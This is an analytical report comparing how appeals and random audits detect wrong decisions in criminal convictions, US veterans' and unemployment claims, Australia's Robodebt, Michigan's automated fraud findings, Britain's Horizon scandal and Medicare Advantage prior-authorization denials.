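Judges' confidence was a poor guide to guilt. They referred to the prisoner's guilt in half of the 133 cases, and in thirteen (10%) they called the evidence "overwhelming", compared with 8% of cases in the matched group. One of the thirteen was Jeffrey Deskovic, and the evidence against him was mainly his own false statements to the police.

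Judges reviewing the same record could also disagree. In 1996 a federal judge ordered relief for Willie Jackson because his trial lawyer had not hired an expert to challenge a bite-mark comparison and Jackson's brother had confessed. The next year a higher court reversed that ruling without giving an opinion. In 2006 DNA tests cleared Jackson and matched his brother.

### Closer review in death-penalty cases

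In testimony to the US Senate, Liebman (2002), a law professor at Columbia University, argued that courts had adopted strict rules on harmlessness and missed objections to cope with the amount of error they found. He had evidence of that amount from *A Broken System* (Liebman, Fagan and West, 2000), a study of 4,578 appeals in state death-penalty cases between 1973 and 1995. According to Columbia University's *Serious, Reversible Error Found In Nearly 7 out of 10 Capital Cases* (2000), courts found serious error in 68% of the cases whose review was complete.

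The figure combines two layers of review. According to a passage of the study quoted by the news site WSWS (2000), state courts threw out 47% of the death sentences, and federal courts then found serious error in 40% of those that had passed state review. Of every 100 sentences, state courts therefore removed 47 and federal courts about 21, for a total of about 68.

A reversal in a capital case seldom means that the prisoner was innocent. On retrial, 7% of the people whose sentences had been overturned were found not guilty of the capital crime. Latzer and Cauthen (2001) objected that the study's 68% reversal rate is misleading as a measure of wrong verdicts, because it combines reversals of the conviction with reversals of the sentence alone. Liebman replied that even researchers who used assumptions he thought highly dubious found a reversal rate above 50%. His reply supports a high total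 but doesn't answer the objection, because the total still doesn't separate prisoners who should have received a life sentence from those who were innocent.

The reversal rate also depended on who reviewed the case. News On 6, an Oklahoma broadcaster, reported rates of 73% in Florida, 52% in Texas and 18% in Virginia. The study attributed Virginia's low rate partly to the state's strict limits on appeals and partly to the region's federal appeals court, which seldom reversed. That court also ruled against Holdren.

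Better lawyers ought to help, since the most common faults included defence lawyers missing important evidence and officials withholding it. Finding either usually takes an investigation outside the trial record. Federal law provides a lawyer for poor prisoners who challenge a death sentence in federal court, but other prisoners often have none. Among Garrett's exonerees, seven of those sentenced to death (58%) won a reversal. All seven had been convicted of both rape and murder. Among exonerees convicted of both crimes but not sentenced to death, 4 of 21 (19%) won one. These numbers are small, and Garrett found the evidence in many of the capital cases surprisingly weak, so closer review may not fully explain the difference.

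At least five of those seven were convicted again by a second jury. Ray Krone's conviction rested entirely on bite-mark evidence. He won a new trial over that evidence and was convicted again. Better lawyers and more careful judges could get these prisoners another hearing, but a new jury still had to decide without the DNA evidence that later cleared them.

### Who found the errors, and how long it took

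In 158 of Garrett's 200 cases, the prisoner sought the DNA test through a lawyer or an innocence project, a non-profit group that investigates such claims. In 22 cases, police, prosecutors or the FBI started the testing. The prisoners had served 12 years on average. Courts at first refused 16 of them a test, and denied relief to at least 12 after early results pointed to their innocence. Forty-one needed a pardon from the state's executive.

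The wait for exoneration has not become shorter. The National Registry of Exonerations' *2024 Annual Report* (2025), which covers cases with and without DNA evidence, recorded 147 exonerations in 2024, after an average of 13.5 years lost to imprisonment. Innocence organisations or conviction integrity units, which some prosecutors set up to re-examine their own office's cases, helped with 93 of them (63%). Since 1989 the yearly number of exonerations without such help has stayed fairly level, while the total has grown. The Registry infers that the growth comes at least partly from the spread of these groups. The number of exonerations is therefore a better measure of how hard people look for wrongful convictions than of how often juries make mistakes.

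The Registry had found 97 exonerations for 2025 by April 2026, according to report passages in The Charles Smith Blog's *April 14* (2026). That is the lowest figure in any of its annual reports since 2013, although late discoveries will raise it, as they raised the 2024 figure from 147 to 158. In 55 of the 97 cases, officials had failed to disclose evidence helpful to the defendant, according to the same report (Levy, *April 29; National Registry*, 2026). Prisoners can hardly challenge the withholding of a document they don't know exists. Sometimes the missing fact turned up by luck. Sherman Townsend, convicted of burglary in Minnesota, met the man who had identified him when both were in prison, and the man admitted committing the burglary himself.

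DNA can expose only some kinds of error. A co-founder of the Innocence Project estimated that about 80% of felony cases involve no biological evidence to test. Long sentences for rape and murder also leave time for years of investigation, but someone serving six months for a minor offence will be released before anyone looks into the case.

Drug cases in Houston show some errors of that smaller kind. Prosecutors there discovered that scores of people had pleaded guilty to possessing drugs before the laboratory reported that the substances were not illegal drugs. Over four years, courts cleared nearly 140 defendants. Some may have believed they were guilty, and others may have taken a plea to get home sooner. By pleading guilty, they gave up the chance to contest the charge at trial, and the errors came to light because the laboratory tested the substances anyway.

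## Veterans' and unemployment claims: appeals compared with random audits

The Houston laboratory exposed wrong drug convictions because it tested the substances whether or not anyone had complained. Two American benefit programmes deliberately do something similar by auditing a random sample of their decisions. People who lose can also appeal, so two checks cover the same kind of decision.

The US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) pays veterans for disabilities that come from military service. If it refuses a claim, the veteran can appeal to the Board of Veterans' Appeals, a body of some 90 judges inside the department, and then to a separate court, the US Court of Appeals for Veterans Claims. The court seldom awards a benefit itself. It usually remands the case, which means sending it back to the Board for a new decision.

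### An experiment in reviewing drafts

In 1998 the Board began to choose draft decisions at random for an extra check by a team of its best staff lawyers. When the team found a legal error, it wrote to the judge and suggested a correction before the decision went out. The Board wanted to measure its accuracy and reduce the number of cases the court sent back.

Drafts were chosen for the extra check at random, so the reviewed and unreviewed decisions should have been alike in every other way. If the review worked, courts should have sent back fewer of the reviewed decisions. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues (2019) tested this in *Quality Review of Mass Adjudication*, using internal data on nearly 600,000 cases from 2003 to 2016, when the Board reviewed 5–10% of drafts. The four researchers, including David Ames, who had run the review office, found no appreciable effect on appeals or remands.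 Their estimates were precise, so a small sample doesn't explain the result.

For over a decade, the Board told Congress that 91–95% of its decisions were accurate. But when veterans appealed decisions that the reviewers had found free of error, the court sent back nearly three-quarters of them, according to Stanford News' *Stanford Research Finds Flaws in Veterans’ Claims System* (2019).

The gap lasted through at least fiscal year 2024. *VA Disability Benefits* (Curda, 2023), testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, gives figures for fiscal year 2022. The Board's reviewers found errors in 144 of 1,779 drafts sampled under its newer appeal rules, an accuracy rate of 91.9%, while the court sent back all or part of more than 80% of the decisions that veterans appealed. *7 Years of the Appeals Modernization Act* (Hennings, 2026),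 by a former Board judge who now works for a law firm that represents veterans, gives figures for fiscal year 2024. Reviewers found 159 errors in 3,598 decisions, and the court still returned about 80% of the cases it reviewed.

### Why the reviewers and the court disagreed

Both figures could be right if veterans mostly appeal the bad decisions, and the totals alone don't rule this out. Liermann (2023), testifying for the veterans' organisation DAV, reported that the court disposed of 8,164 appeals in fiscal year 2022. It sent back 3,629 cases in full and 3,245 in part, a total equal to about 7% of the 95,294 decisions the Board issued that year. The reviewers had found errors in about 5% of decisions under the old rules and 8% under the new ones. If veterans had appealed nearly every wrong decision and few of the others, the Board could have been about 94% accurate and still have lost most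 of its cases in court.

In that case, though, the court would rarely have found fault with decisions that the reviewers had passed, but it sent back most of those too. The reviewers reported defective reasoning at one-sixth of the court's rate, according to *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*, an article by two of the researchers for the Stanford policy institute SIEPR. Selection can't explain that difference, because the court and the reviewers judged the same decisions.

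The court's 80% overstates the share of bad decisions among all those the Board issues, because veterans choose which ones to appeal. The Board makes the same point when it says that veterans leave over 92% of its decisions unappealed. But many veterans in that 92% had won, or had received a remand from the Board itself, which they can't take to court. Only 20% of the Board's decisions under the newer rules in fiscal year 2025 were plain denials. In 2013 the Board denied 10,143 appeals, and veterans took 3,673 of them (36%) to court, according to a practitioner's article for the Federal Bar Association (2015).

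The court may also have applied a stricter test than the reviewers. About three-quarters of the reasons it gave for sending cases back were that the Board had not explained its findings adequately. In its reply to GAO, the Board called this test subjective. It added that most remands come from agreements between the two sides' lawyers, which no judge has examined, and that the court reverses only one or two dozen of the 7,000–9,000 appeals filed each year. Hennings cites research by Ridgway and Ames showing that after a remand the Board often reaches the same result with better-written reasons. But court officials told GAO that when the VA agrees to a remand, it generally acknowledges an error of fact or law, or a need for more information.

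A remand is therefore good evidence of a flaw in the written decision, but weak evidence that the Board should have paid the veteran. The standard of review also explains much of the contrast with the low success rates in investment arbitration and criminal appeals. A veteran can often get a new decision just by showing that the old one ignored an argument, whereas an innocent prisoner could prove a legal mistake and still lose because the judges thought it harmless.

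The strongest explanation for the gap is that the reviewers were looking for different errors than the court was. They counted only errors they considered "undebatable", and a majority of the team and its chief had to agree on each one. Whether a judge explained a finding well enough is nearly always debatable, so this rule excluded much of what the court objected to.

The Board also had a reason to keep the rule narrow. Ho and colleagues found from internal records that every additional error the team reported to a judge also lowered the accuracy rate that the Board gave Congress, so correcting errors conflicted with reporting high accuracy. They concluded that the programme's failure was likely "by design". In the companion article *Due Process and Mass Adjudication*, Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues argued that the Board used the programme to reassure Congress.

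Even the errors that the reviewers found may have remained in the final decisions. Judges can ignore the team's suggestions, and GAO found that the Board did not track whether anyone corrected the errors before decisions went out. A bill before Congress would require the Board to make sure, as far as practicable, that they are corrected. The Board had also lost the original error counts for two of the four years GAO examined, so GAO could not verify the accuracy rates for those years.

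Neither check mainly tested whether the veteran qualified for the money. The reviewers have a category for plain mistakes that clearly changed the result, but in fiscal year 2022 they put only 4 of 261 errors in it. This small number and the court's rare reversals could mean that the Board seldom refuses a veteran who clearly qualifies, or that the reviewers and the court require so much certainty that they rarely call a result wrong.

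### A rough detection rate for veterans' appeals

The 2013 figures allow a rough estimate of the detection rate if a "wrong" denial means one that the court would send back. If the court returned 75% of the 3,673 denials that veterans appealed, or about 2,755, the rate depends on how many of the other 6,470 denials it would have returned if it had seen them.

| Share of unappealed denials that the court would have returned | All wrong denials | Detection rate |
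|---|---|---|
| 75%, the same as for appealed denials | 7,600 | 36% |
| 40% | 5,300 | 52% |
| 6%, close to the reviewers' own error rate | 3,100 | 88% |

The last row is hard to believe, because the reviewers missed most of the flaws that the court found. The estimate also rests on four assumptions:

- The court's rate of return for 2013 denials was close to the three-quarters that the researchers reported for decisions that had passed review.
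- Every return reflects a real flaw, although many came from agreements between lawyers.
- The court missed no flaws in the denials that it upheld.
- Unappealed denials were no worse than appealed ones. If veterans with the worst decisions were also the likeliest to give up, the detection rate could be below 36%.

The last assumption is plausible because lawyers help to choose the cases. A federal law makes the government pay the legal costs of many people who beat it in court. In fiscal year 2022 the court dealt with 6,534 applications for these payments, nearly as many as the 6,874 appeals in which veterans had at least part of their case sent back. A lawyer who depends on the payments has good reason to turn down weak cases. This resembles Shavell's subsidy, except that the government pays it mainly to people who turn out to have had good grounds.

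No such estimate is possible for wrong results, because nobody knows how many veterans who didn't appeal should have received more money. Challenges to the VA's first decisions, made before a case reaches the Board, don't show this either. In fiscal year 2025 the VA granted 48% of 685,669 supplemental claims and 24% of 283,975 requests for a more senior official to review the same file. Supplemental claims rest on new evidence, so only the second figure comes close to meeting the conditions for a minimum count of errors. That figure also depends on the reviewers: it was 14.5% in 2019, and Hennings attributes the rise to senior officials becoming more willing to overrule their colleagues.

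### Audits of refused unemployment claims

Unemployment insurance has a more searching audit. American states decide the claims under federal oversight. Every week each state draws random samples of paid and refused claims for independent investigators to audit, according to the U.S. Department of Labor's *Benefit Accuracy Measurement State Data Summary*. The investigators do more than reread the file. They verify its facts, obtain missing information and do new fact-finding of their own, as the National Employment Law Project, a group that campaigns for workers, explains in NELP's *Proposed Performance Standards for Equitable Access to Unemployment Insurance* (2023). It gives these national averages for 2020:

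| Type of refusal | Typical reason | Wrongly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Monetary | The worker had not earned enough | 17.68% |
| Separation | The worker had quit, or lost the job through misconduct | 10.25% |
| Nonseparation | The worker was not available for work, gave too little information or did not search for a job as required | 13.11% |

In New Mexico, 45% of monetary refusals were wrong, compared with 1% or less in the states with the lowest rates. The pandemic overwhelmed many state offices in 2020, so that year may not be typical.

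These auditors also separate mistakes in handling a claim from mistakes in its result, which the Board and the court mostly did not. In a 2024 specimen report from the U.S. Department of Labor, for a state it calls "ZZ", auditors found some error in 41% of nonseparation refusals, but only 14% of the workers should have been paid. In the remaining 27% of refusals, the state made a mistake but was still right to refuse. Counting every mistake as a wrong refusal would almost triple the rate of wrong refusals.

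Estimating a detection rate requires a count of successful appeals against the same group of refusals. Suppose a state refuses 30,000 claims because of how the job ended, and appeals overturn 1,200 of them. If auditors find that 12% of such refusals are wrong, then 3,600 workers were wrongly refused, and appeals corrected a third of those errors. New evidence is less of a problem here than in the veterans' system, because the auditors also look for facts missing from the file.

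The small sample is a bigger problem, because a state audits only about 130 refusals of each type a year. The 2025 specimen from the U.S. Department of Labor gives a rate of 11.55% for monetary refusals, with a margin of error of nearly six percentage points either way. With a similar margin, the true error rate in the example could be anywhere from 6% to 18%, which would put the detection rate anywhere from 67% down to 22%.

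Linking the two checks case by case would be more precise. Agarwal and colleagues mention that the audit programme has kept linked records since 2001, so a researcher could take the refusals that auditors found to be wrong and count how many were overturned on appeal. The programme covers 52 state agencies. If each audits about 400 refusals a year and one in eight is wrong, one year would yield about 2,600 wrong refusals, enough to estimate the national detection rate to within about two percentage points.

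That estimate would probably still be too high. Auditors and claimants both find obvious mistakes easiest to spot, so claimants are also less likely to appeal the errors that auditors miss. The same problem affects a popular way to estimate the total number of errors. Suppose auditors find 100 wrong refusals in a group, appeals find 80, and 20 are on both lists. Appeals caught a fifth of the errors that auditors found. If the 80 errors found on appeal are also a fifth of all errors, the total is 400. But if the obvious errors appear on both lists, the overlap is too large and the estimated total is too low. Agarwal and colleagues consider the method useless for online moderation for this reason. An investigator's phone call might also prompt a worker to appeal, which would raise the detection rate in the sample above the rate for everyone else.

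### Errors that only one check can find

| Error | Appeals | Random audits |
|---|---|---|
| The Board explains its decision badly | The court often objects | The Board's reviewers seldom count it |
| The Board remands a case unnecessarily | The veteran can't appeal | The reviewers' most common finding under the newer rules |
| An agency pays someone who doesn't qualify | The person paid has no reason to complain | Auditors of paid claims can find it |
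| A state wrongly refuses a worker who then gives up | Nobody objects | Investigators can find it |

Unnecessary remands made up 31% of the errors that the Board's reviewers recorded under the newer rules in fiscal years 2020–2022. These remands delay veterans' cases, but they never appear in the court's figures. Unemployment auditors can also record mistakes that a state can no longer correct. The coding rules in the U.S. Department of Labor's *UI Benefit Accuracy Measurement Fact Sheet* include a category, "technically proper due to finality rules", for decisions that were wrong but have become final.

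Appeals and random audits can both miss an error in the rule itself. If a state misreads the law, its investigators may misread it the same way, and few workers would recognise the mistake. The danger is greater when software applies one rule to every file, as Michigan's did when it searched for unemployment fraud.

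## Automated debt and fraud decisions in Australia and Michigan

In Australia, the faulty rule treated yearly income as if it had been earned evenly through the year. People on income support there may work, but their payment depends on their earnings in each fortnight, which they report as they go along. From 2015 the welfare department compared these reports with the yearly pay that employers had declared to the tax office. If the two differed and the recipient could not explain why, software divided the yearly figure equally among the fortnights and billed the recipient for the supposed overpayment. The Australian judge Kyrou (2024) explains in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that the process became known as Robodebt because it ran with hardly any staff.

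This can create a debt that the person doesn't owe. Suppose a simplified benefit pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. A student earns A$1,300 a fortnight for ten fortnights, then loses the job and claims the benefit for the other sixteen fortnights of the year, truthfully reporting no earnings. The employer declares A$13,000 and gives the whole year as the period of work. The software averages this to A$500 a fortnight, which would reduce the benefit to A$300, so it calculates an overpayment of A$200 for each of the sixteen fortnights.

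| | Student with a ten-fortnight job | Worker with steady pay who hid it |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings while on the benefit | A$0 | A$500 a fortnight |
| Earnings reported | A$0 | A$0 |
| Yearly pay on the tax record | A$13,000 | A$13,000 |
| True overpayment | A$0 | A$3,200 |
| Overpayment found by averaging | A$3,200 | A$3,200 |

The department also added a 10% "recovery fee", so the student would owe A$3,520. A calculation from the yearly total alone cannot tell these two people apart. An officer could do so by asking the employer for pay records, as officers often did before Robodebt. The blog Austaxpolicy points out that the assumption of steady pay fits students especially poorly because the tax year and the academic year do not coincide.

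The department's own lawyers advised in December 2014 that averaging was inconsistent with the legislation. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry, also examined the pilot, whose results implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate, according to the passages in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*. The government went ahead despite these warnings. Staff had previously raised about 20,000 debts a year by hand, and the software raised up to 20,000 a week, according to Carney (2026), in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission*. In all, it raised 794,000 debts against 526,000 people. Some of these people may really have owed money, like the steady worker in the table, but averaging had not proved it.

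### How few debts reached a tribunal

A recipient who disputed a debt had a better forum than most of the losing parties described so far. The Administrative Appeals Tribunal charged no fee for social security cases. Its members considered the facts and the law afresh and could replace the department's decision with their own, which an ICSID committee cannot do.

Very few people took their debts to the tribunal. Kyrou reports that between 2016 and 2022 it made 431 decisions that questioned averaging and around 114 that accepted it. With 794,000 debts raised, the challenge rate was about 0.07%, or one debt in 1,450. The reversal rate was 79%. The detection rate was about 0.05%, so the department raised more than 1,800 other debts for every one the tribunal rejected. Carney, using the Commission's compilation of cases, puts the share of debts that reached outside review at one in 2,000.

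These figures leave out internal reviews, and nobody knows how many there were. The department had not tagged Robodebt cases, so to find the ones that went to the tribunal, staff had to search debt files by hand for suspicious runs of identical fortnightly earnings. Repeating that for internal reviews was not feasible. Some people probably got a debt cancelled earlier, for instance by sending in old payslips.

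Before going to the tribunal, a recipient had to ask the original decision-maker to reconsider, a step the department had invented, and then go to a review officer, as the law required. The tribunal could hear a case only after the department issued a final decision. Carney says the department deliberately avoided issuing these decisions and stalled people who pressed for them.

The burden of proof had also moved to recipients, who had to show what they had earned up to five years before, though nobody had told them at the time that they would need to. The department had legal powers to get the same records from employers but had stopped using those powers. Meanwhile, people still on benefits had 28 days to agree a repayment plan before the department began to deduct money from their payments.

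The debts were also small. Those the government eventually repaid or wrote off totalled A$1.751 billion, or about A$2,200 each, and a few hours of a lawyer's time could cost that much. In Shavell's terms, $R_c$ was high because most challengers won, but $c$ was even higher for people who had lost their payslips or needed help.

### Defeats that set no precedent

Carney is not a neutral source on this, because he sat on the tribunal and rejected the averaging method himself in March 2017. Before the hearing, he sent the department questions of law and invited it to attend. The department did not attend, and its written submissions skipped two of his questions and did not address whether averaging was lawful. Carney ruled that averaged tax data could not prove an overpayment.

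The department's lawyers could find no ground for challenging the ruling. The department could respectably have stopped averaging, or appealed to the tribunal's second tier in the hope of a different answer, but it did neither. The first tier sat in private and did not publish its decisions, whereas the second tier usually published. By dropping the one debt and not appealing, the department kept each ruling between itself and one recipient.

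It did this every time. In later cases it didn't tell the tribunal what Carney had decided, and it defended its practice by saying that some members still accepted averaging. Those members might have decided differently if they had seen their colleagues' reasons. In May 2018 somebody recommended in writing against an appeal because it would bring averaging "squarely into the public arena".

The department had a financial reason to take this approach. At A$2,200 a debt, losing all 431 cases cost it less than A$1 million, while one public defeat put the whole A$1.75 billion at risk. Each recipient had only their own debt at stake, and so had no reason to spend more than that amount on proving the other 793,999 debts unlawful.

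News of the rulings did not spread inside the department either. The Commission found that nobody had told the department's secretary, the official in charge, about them. The New Daily (2023) reported that the manager of the appeals branch admitted to the inquiry that she had not read the key 2017 decision. She said that a branch of 400 people could not read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made in a year, which is about 33 each. A tally of the results would have been enough to expose the problem. Although 431 is far too low to be a useful count of the 794,000 wrong debts, losing four of every five cases was overwhelming evidence against a single rule that the software used in file after file.

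Automated errors differ from the mistakes of 90 veterans' judges, who each go wrong in their own way. When one rule causes all the errors, a detection rate of 0.05% could be enough, provided that somebody applies the first well-reasoned reversal to every other file. An agency that wants to keep its rule therefore has a strong motive to prevent that.

Outside scrutiny also failed. When the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme in 2017, officials withheld the 2014 legal advice.

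Deanna Amato, with help from Victoria Legal Aid, a publicly funded legal service, challenged her debt in the Federal Court, where the department could not keep the dispute private. In November 2019 the government agreed to orders that the debt was unlawful, as BTW Media notes, without a contested trial. At about the same time, more than two and a half years after Carney's ruling, the government stopped raising debts based only on averaging. A class action followed, which the government settled in November 2020, on the day set for trial. In June 2026 the court approved a further A$475 million to settle an appeal over the compensation. The scheme as a whole never went through a contested trial. According to The New Daily (2025), no court will rule on whether officials knowingly broke the law, because the claimants dropped their allegation of deliberate wrongdoing.

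Parliament has since replaced the tribunal. The new one must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, can compel an agency to attend, and has a senior panel whose rulings other members must consider. Its president must report systemic problems to ministers. Kyrou is confident that these changes would have caught Robodebt by March 2017, but he concedes that the department could still have avoided a ruling from the panel by offering to settle.

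Carney is less hopeful, because the reforms do nothing about how few people challenge decisions, and the workings of a new scheme could stay secret in cabinet documents. The first real test went fairly well. In 2024, just before the changeover, a senior panel of the old tribunal found that the department had allocated someone's earnings to the wrong fortnights. The department paused recovery of the affected debts reasonably promptly, and the president reported the problem as a systemic issue to the council, which declined to hold an inquiry.

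### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan's unemployment agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) in 2013. The software looked for conflicts in a claim's records, sent the worker a questionnaire, and could then decide by itself that the worker had committed fraud. Government Technology reports that it did this without human backup from 1 October 2013 to 7 August 2015, on cases dating back to 2007.

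Michigan could take up to four times the amount of the alleged fraud from a worker's wages or tax refunds, and workers had 30 days to contest a finding, according to Michigan Public (2016). With that much money at stake, workers had a strong reason to appeal, but many never heard about the finding. The state's auditor concluded in April 2016 that the agency had failed to give proper notice in 2014, which kept people from appealing in time. These workers were stopped at the first step, before evidence or cost became an issue.

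Those who did appeal nearly always won, with only 8% of appealed fraud findings upheld, according to the auditor. Open Minds' *Michigan’s Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) called this a "92% error rate", but it is a reversal rate, which covers only the cases people appealed. The two rates were close in this case. The state re-examined some of the 53,633 cases that MiDAS had flagged and found 93% of the findings it re-examined wrong, according to Michigan Public's *State review* (2016). When almost every decision is wrong, selection makes little difference, because the people who appeal can't have much better cases than the people who don't.

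The 93% should not be applied to all 53,633 cases. The agency has acknowledged about 20,000 false accusations from the period when the software ran alone, and *Government Technology* describes some 28,000 further findings, made with some human involvement, that had a lower though still significant error rate. *Bridge Michigan*, a news site, gives a higher total of 40,000 people with valid claims. "Wrong" here means that the fraud finding could not stand. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency (2017) cited the lack of any overpayment as the reason for only 5% of its reversals, so some of the others may have involved an honest mistake by the worker. The agency owed refunds in 13% of the reversed cases. In many others it had never collected the penalty, so some of those workers may not have known there was anything to contest.

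The courts took much longer than the re-examination. The state agreed to broad reforms of the system in 2017. A lawsuit by accused workers, *Bauserman v. Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency*, brought US$20 million in 2024, nine years after the software stopped making decisions on its own. Another suit, against companies that supplied the system, was still open at the end of 2024.

### Horizon, and the software nobody could inspect

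In Britain, the victims did learn of the claims against them. The Post Office's accounting software, Horizon, showed shortfalls at local branches, and the Post Office demanded the money from the branch managers and prosecuted some of them. Like the prisoners in Garrett's study, the managers knew the result was false but not what had caused it, and they could not inspect the software to find out. They succeeded only by suing together. The litigation led to two rulings in 2019, one of which found bugs and errors in Horizon.

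### Five ways a challenge can fail

*Beyond Explanation* (Stewart, 2026) sorts the obstacles to challenging an algorithm's decision into five types, all of which appear in these three scandals.

| Type of failure | What the loser lacks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Opacity | The reason for the decision | The Australian department kept the details of its method secret |
| Explanation without evidence | A way to check the reason | Branch managers could not inspect Horizon |
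| Evidence without forum | Somewhere to take the challenge | The Australian department withheld the final decision that opened the way to the tribunal |
| Forum without standards | Clear criteria for success | Tribunal members split 431 to 114 over one method |
| Standards without remedies | A correction after winning | Recipients won, and the department went on averaging |

The last example fits awkwardly, because Stewart has in mind a person who wins and gets nothing, such as a borrower whose credit bureau admits a mistake but leaves the record as it was. The Australians who won did get their own debts set aside, but everyone else got nothing from those wins. A list of obstacles facing one challenger has no separate place for that. It also has no obvious place for Michigan's missing notices, because it starts with somebody who knows that a decision exists. Stewart accepts that the paper's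 proposals deal with individual challenges and not with systemic harm.

The main proposal is a right to test the system. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of their own data and see whether the outcome changed. The company or agency would not have to reveal how the software works. The Australian student could have entered the A$13,000 as ten payments and seen the debt fall to zero, without a lawyer to explain what averaging does. Branch managers might have gained even more if a test copy had reproduced Horizon's bugs. In Michigan the right would have helped little, because the 30 days could have run out before the worker heard of the finding. Stewart would also limit testing of fraud detection systems to licensed representatives, so that fraudsters could not use it to learn how to avoid detection.

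To support the proposal, Stewart collected 168 legal disputes over automated decisions from 2012 to 2025, of which 120 had ended. Challengers who obtained at least some evidence about the system's behaviour succeeded in 101 of 109 cases (93%), and those who obtained none succeeded in 1 of 11 (9%). The quality of the explanation made no visible difference. All four challengers who received a detailed explanation but no evidence lost.

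The coding is rough, but coding errors can't explain a gap this large. One person classified every case. The paper's tables give both 11 and 13 as the number of finished cases that lacked evidence. The text also describes three cases as lost despite access, while the case list records no access for them. Correcting these errors would barely change the percentages. The larger problem is the selection effect that Priest and Klein identified. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, strong cases are more likely to win a court order for documents, and companies often settle once damaging documents come out. Stewart acknowledges this and claims only that, among disputes that reach litigation, challenges tend to fail for lack of evidence.

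Robodebt fits that pattern less well than its entry in the sample suggests. Stewart records it, like *Bauserman* and the two Horizon rulings, as a success with full access to evidence. But hundreds of Australians had won at the tribunal long before the inquiry opened the department's files, because the flaw was visible in the debt calculation itself. Those rulings did not bind the department in later cases. Because the sample consists of lawsuits, it also counts Robodebt as a single win and leaves out the hundreds of thousands of people who never challenged their debts.

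## Medicare Advantage: denied treatment and appeals

American health insurers have to count the appeals they receive from Medicare Advantage patients, whereas nobody knows how many Australians asked the welfare department to reconsider a Robodebt bill. Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people aged 65 and over and for some younger disabled people. About 33 million of them were in Medicare Advantage in 2024. Under this program, the government pays a private insurer a fixed amount per patient, so the insurer makes more money if it pays for less care.

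A Medicare Advantage insurer must cover whatever ordinary Medicare would, but it can require a doctor to get its approval before an expensive service, such as a scan or a stay in a rehabilitation hospital. This is called prior authorization, and some insurers now use AI to help review the requests. If the insurer refuses, the patient can go without the care, pay for it themselves or appeal, usually to the same insurer. Their doctor can also appeal for them.

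The newest full counts come from *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026), an analysis of government data by KFF, a health policy research organisation.

| 2024 | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Requests decided | 52.8 million | |
| Requests denied, in full or in part | 4.1 million | 7.7% of requests |
| Denials appealed | about 470,000 | 11.5% of denials |
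| Denials overturned, in full or in part | about 380,000 | 80.7% of appeals |

Insurers therefore overturned about 9.3% of all their denials (11.5% × 80.7%). Nobody appealed the other 3.6 million.

Appeal and overturn rates differ widely between companies. Patients appealed 19.9% of denials at CVS Health and 1.6% at Kaiser. Centene overturned 95.5% of appealed denials, while Kaiser overturned 51%.

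In 2025, the largest Medicare Advantage insurers denied 12% of non-urgent requests and overturned 67% of the denials that patients appealed, according to KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026). These rates can't be multiplied in the same way, because insurers didn't have to publish how many denials patients appealed. The fall from 81% to 67% may not be real, because the newer figure leaves out urgent requests and smaller insurers.

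### A random sample of denials

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), the department's internal watchdog, has checked denials whether or not anybody appealed. *Some Medicare Advantage Organization Denials of Prior Authorization Requests Raise Concerns* (HHS Office of Inspector General, 2022) used a random sample of 250 prior authorization denials that 15 large insurers issued in the first week of June 2019. After investigators dropped three that didn't qualify, specialists in Medicare's rules read the remaining files, and a doctor also read those that depended on medical need. The investigators counted a service as medically necessary only if a panel of three doctors agreed.

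They estimated that 13.3% of the denials were for requests that met Medicare's coverage rules, with a confidence interval of 8.9% to 19.3%. In one case, an insurer refused a $112 walker to a 76-year-old with post-polio syndrome who was at risk of falling. The insurer's guidelines allowed one walking aid every five years, a limit Medicare doesn't have, and the patient already had a cane.

Some of these denials may have been right. Medicare let insurers add their own clinical criteria if these were no more restrictive than Medicare's, but its guidance was too vague for the inspector general to tell which criteria broke that rule. The government has since tightened the wording, effective 2024, so the error rate may have changed.

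### Why the two figures cannot be divided

The inspector general's investigators recorded what had happened to each denial in their sample. Of the estimated 1,631 wrong denials in that week, insurers had reversed 343 within three months, a detection rate of 21%. That rate is based on only nine sampled cases, so the true rate could easily be 10% or 40%. It is very unlikely to be 70%, the result of dividing the 9.3% of denials that insurers overturn on appeal by the 13.3% that are wrong.

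Part of the gap comes from mixing years. Patients appealed only 7.5% of denials in 2019 and won just over eight in ten of those appeals, so insurers overturned about 6% of denials. Dividing this 6% by 13.3% still gives about 45%, twice the linked figure.

Much of the rest probably comes from reversals that corrected no error. Some appeals may include records that the insurer hadn't seen, and an insurer may also reverse a denial to avoid a dispute. If a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case goes automatically to an independent reviewer. KFF reports that the inspector general suggested this may lead insurers to look harder at a first appeal. An insurer could equally approve a $300 scan to avoid having to defend the denial.

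The sample gives a rough idea of how common such reversals are. Wrong denials that insurers reversed made up 2.8% of all denials, while insurers overturned about 6% of all denials on appeal that year. So perhaps half or more of the successful appeals were against denials that the investigators would have judged correct. A minimum count of errors based on appeal records would have to be reduced by at least that share.

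### Which wrong denials patients left alone

The inspector general's report describes all 30 wrong denials in the sample, so readers can see which ones patients and doctors challenged.

| Service refused | Wrong denials | Reversed on appeal | Reversed another way |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scans | 8 | 3 | 0 |
| Nursing or rehabilitation after hospital | 7 | 3 | 0 |
| Injections | 6 | 1 | 0 |
| Equipment for use at home | 4 | 0 | 0 |
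| Consultations and surgery | 5 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 30 | 7 | 2 |

Reviewers reversed every wrong denial that was appealed. Nearly all the losses came earlier, when patients and doctors did not appeal. In Garrett's study, by contrast, most of the innocent prisoners did appeal, but the judges failed to recognise the error.

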